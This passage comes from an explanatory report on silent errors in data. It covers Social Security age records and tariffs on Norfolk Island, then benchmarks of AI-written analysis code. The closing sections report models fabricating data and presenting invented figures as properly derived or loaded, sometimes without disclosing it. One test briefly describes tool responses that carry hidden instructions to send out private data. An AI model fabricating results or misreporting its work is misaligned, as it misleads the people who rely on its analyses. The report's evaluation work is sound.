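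| Age according to the records | Records with no death marked (millions) |
|---|---|
| 100 to 109 | 4.73 |
| 110 to 119 | 3.63 |
| 120 to 129 | 3.47 |
| 130 to 139 | 3.94 |
| 140 to 149 | 3.54 |
| 150 to 159 | 1.35 |
| 160 to 169 | 0.12 |
| 170 or more | 0.01 |

An explanation based on a default date spread within days. Social Security runs on software written in COBOL, an old programming language with no built-in type for dates. According to the explanation, when a birth date is missing, the system uses 20 May 1875, a date that appears in the international date standard ISO 8601, so the person would look about 150 years old in 2025. Jacobson (2025), in *Are 150-year-old Americans receiving Social Security checks, as Elon Musk said?*, reported that experts who had worked closely with the agency found this plausible. Hussein (2025), in *New Social Security chief contradicts Trump's claims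 that millions of dead people*, for the Associated Press, also traced part of the confusion to a default more than 150 years in the past.

The claim that unknown birth dates defaulted to 1875 is almost certainly wrong. Somebody born on 20 May 1875 was still 149 in February 2025, so millions of such defaults would have swelled the 140–149 group, or the 150–159 group if the system simply subtracted the years. Neither group stands out, and both are smaller than the 130–139 group. iter.ca's *There is no 1875 epoch* looked at single birth years, which would show a spike that a ten-year group could obscure, in a 1% sample of all Social Security numbers issued before 2007. It found no spike at 1875.

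Thompson raises other objections in the same essay. The sample contained 5,935 people with birth years before 1870 and four with no birth year, so the agency's files could hold both earlier dates and blanks. The agency created its main benefits file in 1962, but the date standard did not appear until 1988. The standard mentions 1875, the year diplomats signed the treaty on the metre, only as a reference date for the calendar. Thompson adds that a person born in 1875 would have been 87 in 1962 and might well have been drawing a pension, which would make 1875 a very strange code for "unknown".

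Social Security's files did contain some invented birth years, but the date was different. Compson (2011), in *The 2006 Earnings Public-Use Microdata File*, a description of that same sample by one of the agency's researchers, reports that a coding error had given many people the birth year 1900. The table that Musk posted shows no obvious excess of people born around that year either. It does include 2,786 people aged 200 or more. Their birth dates must be wrong, since they would have been over 110 when the government issued the first Social Security numbers in 1936.

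Nearly all the other records appear to belong to real people who have died. The Social Security Administration (SSA) had known about them for years. *Numberholders Age 112 or Older Who Did Not Have a Death Entry* (2015), an audit by the SSA's Office of the Inspector General, counted 6.5 million people aged 112 or older with no death on file. At the time, researchers knew of only 35 living people in the world that old. The audit also had a data-selection error. The auditors later found that they had inadvertently counted only records with two particular entry codes, so the true number was higher.

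A second audit, SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023), found 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier with no death on their record. The auditors think most of them died decades ago, before anyone reported deaths electronically. About 18.4 million were receiving no payments and had reported no earnings in 50 years. In many cases the agency knew about the death but had written it down somewhere else:

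- A man born in 1901 had two Social Security numbers. The agency recorded his death in 1988 under one of them only.
- A woman born in 1917 died in 2005. The agency stopped her pension and put the date in her payment file, but not in the main file.
- A man born in 1895 died in 1956. His widow received a survivor's pension until her own death in 1973, and his main record still had no death on it.

The two sets of figures fit together well. The table has 20.8 million people aged 100 or more, 1.9 million more than the audit, but by 2025 this group included people born up to early 1925, about four more years of births than the audit covered. The audit found 3.2 million records for the seven years from 1914 to 1920, or around 460,000 a year, and four more years at that rate would add about 1.8 million. The sharp fall in numbers above age 150 is probably due to when the programme started. It began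 collecting contributions in 1937 from workers under 65, so people born before about 1872 had little reason to get a number.

A default did play a part, but it concerned deaths, not births. The file had no date of death for these people, so the table listed them as not dead. The totals alone should have raised doubts. PolitiFact (2025) added up all the age groups and got more than 398 million people, in a country of about 341 million.

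Payment records contradict the claim that these people were being paid. The 2023 audit found that about 44,000 of the 18.9 million were receiving money, while the Census Bureau estimated that 86,000 people aged 100 or more were living in the country. Hussein reports that since 2015 the agency has automatically stopped payments to anyone older than 115. In *150-Year-Olds Aren't Getting Social Security*, Munnell (2025) compares the roughly 56 million retired workers, spouses and widows who received a payment with the 59 million people who were 65 or older. Another 21 million payments to the dead would have brought the total to 77 million. The comparison is rough, because people can claim a pension from 62, but the gap is far too large for that to matter.

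The missing death records still do some harm. Federal agencies use a list of deaths from the same file to avoid paying dead people, and the auditors calculated that the list omits more than one in ten deaths. Between 2016 and 2020, employers and individuals reported $8.5 billion of earnings under 139,211 Social Security numbers belonging to people aged 100 or more, and one number appeared on 405 wage reports. Jacobson also cites an audit that found $298 million paid to about 24,000 people after their deaths, compared with annual spending of more than $1 trillion.

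The agency rejected a mass correction, which it had estimated would cost between $5.5 million and $9.7 million. It argued that the work would bring it little benefit, and that marking people as presumed dead might expose the personal details of some who were alive. The privacy argument is reasonable for people who are 100 but weak for people who would be 150, and it doesn't apply to the 2.5 million people whose deaths were already in the agency's own records.

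### Exports from an uninhabited island

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced new tariffs (taxes on imports) for nearly every country and territory in the world. Norfolk Island, with about 2,200 people, got a rate of 29%. The rest of Australia got 10%, as did Heard Island and the McDonald Islands, a separate, uninhabited Australian territory near Antarctica. The last known visitors to Heard Island were amateur radio enthusiasts in 2016, according to the BBC's *'Nowhere's safe'*.

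Norfolk Island and the Heard and McDonald Islands have little or no export industry. A couple who run a hair-accessories business from Norfolk Island told the Associated Press (via Newsday) that the island exports nothing to the United States and that their own goods are made in Japan and India. US statistics still showed trade with both territories. gCaptain's *Tiny Australian Outposts, Including Some With No People, Targeted by Trump Tariffs* notes that the US government had recorded trade deficits with Norfolk Island. According to World Bank data, the United States imported $1.4 million of goods from Heard and McDonald in 2022, nearly all of it machinery and electrical products. Two Australian companies fish the waters around those islands, which might explain some exports, but not machinery.

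The Guardian traced the source of much of this trade by comparing US import data with shipping records. Its reporter Nick Evershed, in a post quoted in Global Voices' *Trump's tariffs on penguins and pine trees feel like a late* (2025), explained that people had mislabelled shipments, for instance by confusing Norfolk Island with Norfolk in Virginia or Norfolk in England. The Eastern Daily Press, a newspaper in Norfolk, England, described bills of lading, the documents a carrier issues for a cargo, that listed Norfolk Island as the origin of local firms' goods.

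This error came from a wrong code, not a default value filled in for missing data. The sender's address was known, and someone or some program attached the wrong territory to it. In the eight error classes, it is a mislabelled entity. The published reports do not explain how the wrong origin got onto the forms. A drop-down menu of countries that offers "Norfolk Island" to anyone who types "Norfolk" could have caused the error, but nobody has shown that it did.

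The error then passed through several steps, and each one was working as intended:

1. An importer's paperwork gives Norfolk Island as the origin of a cargo from England.
2. The US government adds up such paperwork to produce its import statistics, so the island acquires exports.
3. The statistics now show the United States buying more from the island than it sells there, which is a trade deficit.
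4. The tariff formula turns the deficit into a rate.

The Office of the US Trade Representative published the formula. In its simplest form it is

rate = ½ × (imports − exports) ÷ imports

where both figures are US trade in goods with the place in question, and no rate is lower than 10%. The official version also divides by two constants, 4 and 0.25, but these multiply to 1 and change nothing. AP's *Polar bear-inhabited islands affected by Trump tariffs* reports that the administration described Norfolk Island as charging the United States 58%, and half of that is 29%. The 58% is therefore not a tariff that the island had set. It means that for every $100 of goods recorded as coming from the island, only $42 went the other way.

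A formula that divides by imports is extremely sensitive to errors when imports are small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an island buys $42,000 of American goods in a year and sells none. The United States has a surplus, so the island's rate is the 10% minimum. If a $100,000 cargo from England is then wrongly recorded as coming from the island, the United States has a $58,000 deficit, which is 58% of imports. The island's rate nearly triples to half that figure, 29%. If the cargo had been correctly recorded as British, it would have been a tiny part of tens of billions of dollars of trade and would not have changed Britain's rate.

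The evidence for Norfolk Island is strong, though the bills of lading are indirect. They show that people made this mistake, but US import statistics come from customs forms, so the bills don't prove that each mistake reached the statistics. Islanders already had the same theory before the shipping records came to light. The business owner in the Associated Press story said a fact-check would have been easy.

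Heard and McDonald are a different case. NPR (2025) found that Census Bureau data showed no trade with the islands in 2024, the year the formula used. The formula divides by imports, so it gives no result when imports are zero. The islands got the 10% minimum rate that applied to every place on the list. The machinery from 2022 may help explain why the islands had an entry in the trade data, but the 10% rate did not depend on it.

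The administration said it had listed the islands on purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that if any place is left off the list, other countries will send their goods through it to avoid the tariffs (The Express Tribune, *US defends tariffs on remote island populated by penguins and seals*, 2025). Companies do reroute goods this way, a practice called transhipment. Nobody can unload a container on Heard Island, but an exporter could name it on a form, and the mislabelled shipments show that such a form might get through. His argument is therefore more plausible than it sounds, although officials could have achieved the same thing by treating the islands as part of Australia, which had the same 10% rate.

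Closing a loophole on Norfolk Island would have required only a rate equal to Australia's, so Lutnick's reason does not explain the 29%. The extra 19 points came only from the recorded deficit. Australia's trade minister, Don Farrell, called the tariffs on the islands "clearly a mistake" and a sign of a rushed process.

The 29% rate also applied to almost no goods actually made on Norfolk Island. US customs charges tariffs based on where a product is made, so the hair-accessories business faced the rates for Japan and India. The importer most likely to owe 29% would have been one whose British goods, subject to a 10% tariff, were again wrongly listed as coming from Norfolk Island.

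## How often does AI-written analysis code give a wrong answer without warning?

Norfolk Island's false exports passed through the US tariff calculation without an error message because every step did what its designers intended. AI-written analysis code can fail in the same way, and since 2025 several research groups have measured how often it does. In the most direct count, about 42% of one data agent's answers were wrong and came with no warning. That agent used a cheap model and faced hard test questions, so the figure is a poor estimate of the error rate in ordinary office work.

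Error rates in other tests vary widely, depending on the questions, the model and how strict the marking is. Most of these tests record only whether an answer was right, not whether a wrong one came with a clear caveat, so some of the errors they count may not have been silent.

### Tables with planted flaws

Google's RADAR benchmark tests whether a model notices that a table is faulty. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, started from 53 questions about real tables on subjects such as health, education and business. By changing the size of the tables and planting flaws in them, they produced 2,980 pairs of a table and a question. There are five kinds of flaw:

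- Missing data: some cells are empty.
- Bad values: a cell holds a placeholder such as −1 or 9999, or an obvious mistake.
- Outliers: a value is far too large or small, such as a $10,000 fare for a short taxi ride.
- Inconsistent formatting: one row has "22 lbs" and another "22 pounds".
- Inconsistent logic: two cells contradict each other, as when a ride ends before it starts.

A test like this needs a known right answer even after the data is damaged. For each question, experts wrote one program that computes the answer and others, 260 in all, that plant flaws in the data. Each flaw-planting program takes the clean table and returns a corrupted version and a repaired version, in which the flaw has been handled properly. The model sees only the corrupted table. The correct answer is what the answer program computes from the repaired one.

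In one of the researchers' examples, the task is to find the average fare per mile for three taxi rides, which cost $3.49, $3.05 and $4.11 a mile. Suppose the program changes the third fare to −1.00. Nobody can work out the real fare from the other columns, so the repaired table leaves that ride out and the correct answer becomes $3.27. Code that averages all three rows returns $2.13, which is still a plausible fare per mile.

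Deleting the row is sometimes the wrong repair. If a patient's body mass index is blank, it can be calculated from the height and weight columns, so the correct answer includes that patient. Each program changes at most 10% of the rows, and ignoring the flaw always leads to a wrong answer or a crash.

Gu and colleagues gave the questions to models that were current in spring 2025 and told them to watch for all five kinds of flaw. The models could write Python code, run it and read the output for up to five rounds. An answer counted as right only if it matched the correct answer exactly, apart from rounding in the last decimal place. The table shows the percentage of right answers for four of the models.

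| Model, using code | Clean | Missing data | Bad values | Outliers | Formatting | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 100 | 51 | 55 | 83 | 79 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 85 | 74 | 55 | 65 | 74 | 45 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 98 | 38 | 42 | 60 | 74 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 96 | 36 | 42 | 31 | 55 | 25 |

o4-mini scored 100% on clean tables and averaged 62% across its five scores on flawed ones. That 38-point drop is large for a model that was told to look for flaws. The paper's introduction reports a 59% drop, but that figure matches only the tables with inconsistent logic, where the model scored 41%.

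Logic errors are probably the hardest because each value looks fine alone. A start time of 15:10 and an end time of 14:30 are both valid times, and comparing the two columns is the only way to see the problem. The low scores for bad values are more surprising, since anyone who looks at the column can easily spot a fare of −1.

Writing code helped the models calculate much more than it helped them notice flaws in the data. On clean tables, GPT-4.1 answered 98% of the questions correctly when it could run Python, but only 17% when it couldn't. On flawed tables, even with code, it got between 26% and 70% wrong. Gu and colleagues saw models apply stock routines, such as deleting every row with a blank, without finding out what was wrong. The scores fit this explanation, since o4-mini with code answered 68% of the questions correctly when the right repair was to delete rows, but 45% when it had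 to work out a value from other cells.

The experts who supplied the questions were encouraged to write ones that leading models would get wrong, so the scores are weak evidence of how often models fail on typical questions. The benchmark also introduces only one kind of flaw at a time, while real tables often have several. The newest models with published scores are now about a year and a half old.

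### Faults that carry no error code

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), a test that includes some newer models, found the same weakness in agents that look things up with tools, such as a search service or a database. Mazumder and Lia ran each task once with working tools and recorded every tool response. They then replayed the task with one response changed, so that any difference in the agent's behaviour came from that fault. The test covers 12 kinds of fault in three groups, with ten scenarios for each kind. The table adds up the results for five agents.

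| Group of faults | Examples | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| The tool fails | A timeout, a refusal for lack of permission | 184 of 200 (92%) |
| The tool returns bad data with no error | Old, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results | 95 of 200 (48%) |
| The response is an attack | Hidden instructions to send out private data | 184 of 200 (92%) |

An agent passed a bad-data scenario only if it recognised the problem. The best agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, passed 39 of the 40 scenarios in which a tool failed but only 29 of the 40 with bad data. The weakest, running on Meta's Llama 3.3, passed 13 of the 40 with bad data. Two of the other agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash and one used GPT-4.1 mini, both 2025 models.

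In one scenario, the five agents had to report India's current population. The changed response contained the 2011 census figure, about 1.21 billion, with the year in a separate field. Three agents reported that figure as current, and the other two gave the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion.

Empty results caused the most trouble. An empty result, like a missing date of death in Social Security's records, is easy to mistake for evidence that there is nothing to find. The five agents handled empty results properly in 21 of 50 attempts, and two of them did so in only one of ten attempts each.

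Mazumder and Lia then gave the Llama agent a rule to repeat failed calls. Its passes rose from 11 of 30 to 30 of 30 for timeouts, server errors and permission refusals. When a call returned old data, it seemed to have worked, so the agent had no reason to repeat it, and passes went from 4 of 10 to 3 of 10.

Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves but took most of the tool-failure scenarios from an existing benchmark, so the bad-data scenarios may simply be harder. They call their finding a hypothesis for this reason. But it agrees with results from the RADAR benchmark, where models also did worst when no individual cell looked wrong.

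### An audit of 580 failed analyses

Yan and colleagues directly examined how an agent's mistakes look to the person who receives them, which neither test above shows. They ran DS-STAR, a data agent that repeatedly checks its own plan and results before it answers, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. KramaBench questions require finding the right files in a large collection, DA-Code covers data cleaning, exploration and machine learning, and DABStep uses financial data.

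DS-STAR delivered a result for 970 of the 1,054 tasks. In 405 of these, the result looked normal but was wrong, and DS-STAR reported no problem. These silent errors made up 41.8% of the results it delivered, 38% of all tasks, and 69.8% of the 580 tasks on which it scored zero.

Yan and colleagues gave each silent error one main category. The last column of the table is a share of the 970 delivered results.

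| Category | Roughly what it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection | The wrong file, period, column or group of records | 17.6% |
| Wrong transformation | Joining or reshaping data in a way that damages it | 12.4% |
| Wrong calculation, wrong output, and fabricated or unsupported data | A faulty formula or method, an answer in the wrong form, or a figure with no source | 11.8% for all three |

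The largest category corresponds to wrong data selection, one of the eight classes. The join without a key that turned two top-five lists into 25 rows belongs with the transformations. The correct table has five rows, matched by rank, so only five of the 25 pairings are right. The usual row order puts a correct pairing at the top, so someone glancing at the table might not notice the error. In another case, an inner join ran successfully but dropped one year of data, and nothing in the output showed that the year was missing.

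The audit covers only runs that scored zero, and some benchmark tasks give partial credit, so it probably misses some partly wrong results. Yan and colleagues had built a competing system, the RADAR runtime, which checks an agent's operations as it works and is unrelated to Google's benchmark. They sorted DS-STAR's errors themselves, but the benchmarks' scoring determined which runs counted as failures.

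The more serious limitation is that every run in the audit used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model. Running DS-STAR on all 104 KramaBench questions cost $3.47, about three cents each. The researchers also ran KramaBench with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and compared the agents' scores with those of human experts from an earlier study.

| Who answered the KramaBench questions | Score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
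| Human experts | 0.768 |
| RADAR runtime with GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.738 |
| RADAR runtime with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.723 |
| Best other agent with GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.610 |
| Best other agent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.532 |
| DS-STAR with GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.530 |
| DS-STAR with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.484 |

Changing the model raised DS-STAR's score by about 0.05, while the RADAR runtime scored about 0.2 higher than DS-STAR with either model. The way an agent works can matter more than which of these two models it uses.

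The experts also lost almost a quarter of the available marks. The best agent beat them in three of the six subjects, though only narrowly in two. On the biomedical questions, the experts had a perfect score and the best agent got 0.667. Each subject had few questions, so the overall comparison is more reliable than the comparisons by subject. It suggests that the best agent was almost as accurate as people on questions that people also find hard.

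### The same wrong number six times

Benchmark questions usually have short answers, but researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, on a whole clinical analysis. They used a published study of 7,802 eyes with a disease that destroys central vision. They had the study's data and original code, so they could compare every step with a known result. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), their report in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, covers 27 runs between February and July 2026.

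The model ran in three Anthropic products: Chat, Code and Cowork. Cowork has the most freedom to choose its own methods. In nine runs the model only had to propose research questions. In nine others it received definitions of three outcomes, wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out. In the last nine it received a detailed plan.

The first outcome was the time until an eye reached good vision. The published analysis included 5,978 eyes. All six Chat and Code runs that started from the outcome definitions included 5,794, which is 184 too few. Each run used a filter that wrongly excluded values exactly on the boundary, and no error message appeared. Someone who repeated the analysis as a check would have got 5,794 again and wrongly taken it as confirmation.

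The missing eyes had little effect on the simplest result, since the median time to good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years whichever group of eyes a run used. The model may have had the right number available, because it recalled 5,978 when the researchers asked it about the published study in separate sessions, without the data. Its reports still used the number from its own code.

A detailed plan fixed this error in seven of the eight runs that finished. But the code often made another error by including the number of eye injections in the statistical model, even though the plan said to leave it out and explained why. In the published analysis, an eye that could read five more letters on a chart at the start was 43% more likely to reach good vision at any given time. Four of the eight runs estimated 22% to 26%, roughly half the published figure.

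One of those four also got a result backwards. It reported that eyes with better sight at the start kept good vision for a shorter time, and called this paradoxical without questioning it. The same run had split the patients' records into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, which inflated the measure of how well its model predicted outcomes from 0.749 to 0.867. A reader would have taken the higher number to mean a better model.

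The researchers also graded 17 written summaries. Eight were satisfactory in every respect, seven had a minor problem, and two had serious problems. One of those two came from the run whose faulty code produced the backwards result. The other claimed that one drug was better at bringing eyes to good vision, although the published analysis found no such difference. The researchers attributed this error to the writing, not the code. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* also reports that a good plan did not guarantee good code. Of the nine runs that wrote their own plans, the one with the least specific plan had one of the most accurate results.

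The published analysis itself relied on a statistical assumption that some of its variables violated, and the model did not test this assumption in any run without a prompt. When the researchers later told the model to run diagnostic tests, it did so in 17 of 18 runs. This suggests that the problem is partly that the model does not check its work unless asked, which is easier to fix than a lack of ability.

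The study used one data set, which people had already cleaned, and one model, which Anthropic has since followed with Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5. Eighteen runs are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that errors can repeat exactly, so agreement between several runs of the same model is weak evidence that the answer is right.

### Finding and making errors in spreadsheets

Spreadsheet tests have become much harder since early 2025. Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, introduced a set of tasks called FLARE and gave about 20 chatbots one attempt at each. Six tasks count towards the overall score, each with a weight:

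score = Σ(task score × weight) ÷ Σ(weights)

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with

(0.125 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) ÷ 8 = 0.667

The chatbots' ranking is not very reliable because some of the marking is doubtful. The paper defines the "bank method" of calculating interest as using 30-day months in one place and the actual number of days in another. It also marks the usual rolling-average formula, `=AVERAGE(A1:C1)` copied along the row, as wrong because somebody could copy it past the end of the data.

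The error-finding tasks are more informative. Thorne planted 12 errors in a simple profit-and-loss spreadsheet. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, GPT-4o mini found two, and the 20 chatbots found 67% on average. People found an average of 60% of planted errors in the experiments that Panko collected, though those used different spreadsheets. The chatbots were fairly good at spotting faulty formulas, but many missed a price of 50 that should have been 500.

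A second task had four errors in formulas that classify triangles. Two of the formulas returned the wrong variable, such as another side instead of the shortest. No chatbot found either error. The formulas use names instead of cell references, so each one looks sensible, and the error is visible only to someone who works through the logic.

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) uses workbooks closer to those in a finance department. Its 321 tasks involve 12 sheets and about 600 changed cells on average. Experts built the correct versions, and two others solved each task independently to confirm that it had only one solution. The benchmark has two scores. The first is the share of the cells needing a change that end up with the right value. The second is the share of tasks in which every cell in the workbook is right. These are the results of the best model, Claude Opus 4.6:

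| Task | Right among cells needing a change | Whole workbook right |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a template | 92% | 53% |
| Building a financial model | 90% | 34% |
| Finding and fixing errors | 50% | 12% |

The model did worst at fixing errors, the skill that matters most when someone asks an AI system to check a workbook. It was not told where the errors were or what kind they were. According to *SpreadsheetBench 2*, the tested models failed mainly because they inspected the workbook too little or chose the wrong cells to change.

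One bad formula can spoil hundreds of cells that depend on it, so 10% of the cells in a financial model can be wrong even if the AI wrote far fewer than 10% of the formulas wrong. The 1% to 5% error rate for people, by contrast, usually counts each mistake once. The AI's errors also cluster in some workbooks. A financial model in this test has about 1,160 cells to change, and if each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, practically no workbook would be completely right, but a third were.

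Uniyal, Singh and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) built another test in *Back to the Future* by removing formulas, charts, pivot tables and colour rules from real workbooks and asking models to restore them. With the shortest instructions, the best strict score was 33.7%, again for Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote VBA, Excel's own programming language. The same model scored 18.7% with a common Python library. Some of the failures may be sensible work that did not match the original file, because a short request often allows more than one reasonable result.

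The product a model runs in also affects how much it checks its work. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which evaluates financial workbooks built by AI, Claude Opus 5 often tested its results against outside benchmark ranges when it ran in Cowork, but rarely did so in the Excel add-in. Checks can also be faulty. The examples include 18 check formulas that checked nothing because they returned #VALUE!, though that error is at least visible to the user.

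The company Surge AI tested the newest models on *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), a set of 70 requests that professionals in 13 fields might send to a colleague with a workbook. The agent has up to an hour and replies in text. An AI judge that can open the workbook then checks the reply against criteria written for that task, about 11 on average, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. In September 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed 38.3% of its attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 29.1%. The median pass rate of the 20 tested configurations was 19.3%.

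Garre and colleagues examined four failures in detail:

- Asked for tenancies with an expiring discount or a usable break clause, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 listed six correct ones and missed three. The missing three qualified only through the break clauses, which were on another sheet.
- Asked which codes on a medical form record that a patient is housebound, OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra gave three of the eight, all correct.
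- Asked for the location of an electrical cabinet, Gemini 3.8 Flash named the wrong one. Only a diagram pasted onto a sheet showed the right one.
- Asked which products were ready, GPT 6 Astra recommended two, although only one was cleared. It stated that the workbook did not identify who was handling a pending certification, but another sheet did.

All four look like finished work. The first two contain nothing false, so checking each listed item would not reveal the problem. The last is worse because it gives the reader a reason not to look for the missing information.

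These pass rates would be higher under more lenient marking, because an agent must meet every criterion to pass a task. An agent that met each of 11 criteria 92% of the time, independently, would pass only 40% of the tasks. *DSAEval* instead uses AI judges that give partial credit for reasoning, code and results. The best of its 13 models scored about 8.3 out of 10 on ordinary data analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first overall, though it is older than any model that Garre and colleagues ranked near the top. A score of 8.3 can include a wrong final figure, because the result counts for only 40% of the mark. The strict scores are therefore more useful to a manager who needs one correct number, and the partial-credit scores to an analyst who will rework a draft.

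### What the tests cannot show about offices and current models

None of these tests measures how often AI-written analyses in real offices are wrong. Their questions are deliberately harder than average. Garre and colleagues, for example, asked professionals to start from work on which AI models had already failed them. Nobody has published a comparable sample of the questions people ask at work, many of which may be as simple as adding up a column.

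Benchmarks also leave out some hazards of real work. A benchmark question has one agreed answer, while a manager's question may be vague, and the data may have several flaws at once. But a manager may also know roughly what the answer should be and reject a wrong one, which no benchmark measures. A study of the error rate in offices would have to count the wrong results that people went on to use.

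Researchers could estimate such a rate the way auditors studied spreadsheets. They would take a random sample of analyses that staff had accepted, have experts redo them from the original data, and record which were wrong and whether the agent had given any warning. They would also need a sample of work done without AI, since people make silent errors too. Of the tests discussed here, only KramaBench includes a score for human experts on the same questions.

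The results also age quickly. The audit of DS-STAR used a cheap model, the clinical study used one that its maker has since replaced twice, and most of the RADAR benchmark's models date from early 2025. Only the test by Garre and colleagues covers models from autumn 2026, and it has no results for anything released after September. In that test, Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies that the older model scored about 10%. Given such large changes between versions, the strongest current models would probably make fewer errors on the same questions than the older rates suggest, but nobody has repeated the audit of silent errors with those models.

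## Which old errors will AI-written code repeat, reduce or spread?

Benchmarks show which kinds of error language models still make, but not how often AI-written analyses in offices are wrong. The table uses this evidence, along with how spreadsheets and scripts work, to give a rough verdict on each of the eight classes of error. "Reduced" means the error should be rarer in AI-written code than in spreadsheets built by hand. "Repeated" means AI-written code also contains it, and "spread" means it is becoming more common or reaching more results.

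| Class | Verdict | Main reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula or range | Reduced in scripts, repeated in spreadsheets | A script can add up a whole column, so no range can stop short | Inference for scripts, tests for spreadsheets |
| Wrong selection of data | Repeated | The model has to guess which records the question means | Strong |
| Dropped records | Reduced for row limits, repeated for joins and filters | Text files have no row limit, but joins still discard unmatched rows | Moderate |
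| Silent type conversion | Reduced for gene names, repeated for codes that look like numbers | Scripts choose one type for a whole column | Software documentation, no counts |
| Default value taken as fact | Repeated | Placeholders look like data | Strong in tests |
| Mislabelled or mismatched entity | Not yet known | Scripts keep rows together, but a model can attach a figure to the wrong name | A few cases |
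| Wrong method or definition | Repeated | Code for the wrong calculation runs just as well | Moderate |
| Invented data | Spread | Models fill gaps in order to finish a task | Strong that it happens, weak on how often |

Nobody seems to have given the same tasks to AI systems writing scripts and to people building spreadsheets, then compared the errors class by class. Every "reduced" entry in the table is therefore an inference from how the software works.

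### What scripts do better

Several old errors come from the spreadsheet itself, so a script avoids them whether a person or an AI writes it. A script that reads a text file has no 65,536-row limit. The line `orders["amount"].sum()` adds up the whole column, so no range can stop five rows early, as Reinhart and Rogoff's did. In 2023 Virginia's alcohol authority botched a lottery with more than 40,000 entries because, as Thorne and Collins recount, someone had sorted only part of the data. The usual pandas sorting command sorts the entire table and keeps each row together, so that mistake is hard to make there.

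AI gives these advantages to people who cannot program. Many of them will ask for a workbook instead of code, because their colleagues use workbooks. A model that writes spreadsheet formulas still has to get the ranges and references right.

A script also records decisions that a written description leaves out. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to reproduce 72 published estimates of how immigration affects support for social policy. With only a description of the methods, the agents at best matched about 1% of the estimates exactly. With the original code, they matched all but one, which the original paper had misprinted. The code contained four choices about preparing the survey data that the original paper had not mentioned. This is evidence for keeping the script, whether a person or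 an AI wrote it. An agent can also run the same check for misprints on any paper that publishes its code and data.

Scripts can also test their own data. The line `assert orders["region"].notna().all()` stops the program if any order has no region. A model can write such lines in seconds, but the clinical study of Claude found that models may not test their work unless asked.

*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) examined 86,726 AI-written programs that had failed to compile or had crashed, and found that the code often lacked basic checks on its input. This is weak evidence about data analysis because the programs were answers to contest problems, where the input is normally guaranteed to follow a fixed format. They were also written in C, C++, Java and Rust, which analysts seldom use, and most came from small or old models. The study left out programs that ran but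 gave the wrong answer.

### Old errors that scripts do not fix

AI-written code repeats errors that begin with a misunderstanding, because a script carries out a wrong instruction as written. The clearest case is selecting the wrong data, which was the largest group of silent errors in the audit by Yan and colleagues and caused the error that six runs of the clinical study shared. A request for "March sales" leaves the model to decide which date column to use, whether refunds count and where the month ends. People have to make the same choices, but a long-serving clerk may know the answers.

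Wrong methods and definitions carry over for the same reason, and joins still drop unmatched records whoever writes them.

Default values are as dangerous in a script as in a spreadsheet. In one year of the survey that Alizadeh and colleagues used, the income column holds 999,996 for people who gave no answer. Code that reads this as income treats them as earning almost a million. The published paper did not explain how to treat the value, and the AI agents handled it differently from run to run. Together, this and three other undocumented choices changed the number of people in the analysis by up to about 1,000. A human analyst with the same files would have had the same problem.

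Silent type conversion is harder to judge. Scripts leave gene names intact but corrupt other codes under default settings, and nobody seems to have counted how often models change those settings.

There is even less evidence on mislabelled entities. Scripts move whole records together, so they should prevent shifted rows like the one in the Sutter County case. But a model can match two tables by name instead of by a stable identifier, or put the right number beside the wrong name when it writes the report. No study has measured whether scripts prevent more of these errors than models introduce.

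### Invented data

People also invent data in spreadsheets, usually on purpose, but a language model can put made-up figures in a report without anyone intending fraud. In 1999, according to Thorne and Collins, workers at the Sellafield nuclear site in England copied completed inspection records for fuel pellets and changed the batch numbers. An inspector uncovered the fraud after noticing that successive batches had suspiciously similar data.

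In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) built 33 research tasks that could not be completed honestly and gave them to seven models, including GPT 5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The right response was to stop and explain why. In three tasks the data was missing, and all seven models generated data, sometimes without disclosing it. In one undisclosed case, the data file had nine column headings and no rows. Claude reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave a bearing temperature of 62.3°C, named four machines that did not exist and drew up a maintenance schedule for them.

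The instructions were part of the cause. When the researchers removed wording that pressed the models to finish, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. The models still made up data just as often, but they usually disclosed it. That is a large improvement for readers, who can discard a figure labelled as made up.

Invention also turns up in tests that don't set out to provoke it:

- *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test on investment-banking tasks, sorted the failures of an agent running on GPT-5.4. In 13% of them, the agent had replaced missing data with made-up figures and reported them as properly derived.
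- In *PRBench* (2026), where agents had to reproduce physics papers, some met errors in their own code and then wrote result files from simplified formulas or typed-in values. The files had the required format, but several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.
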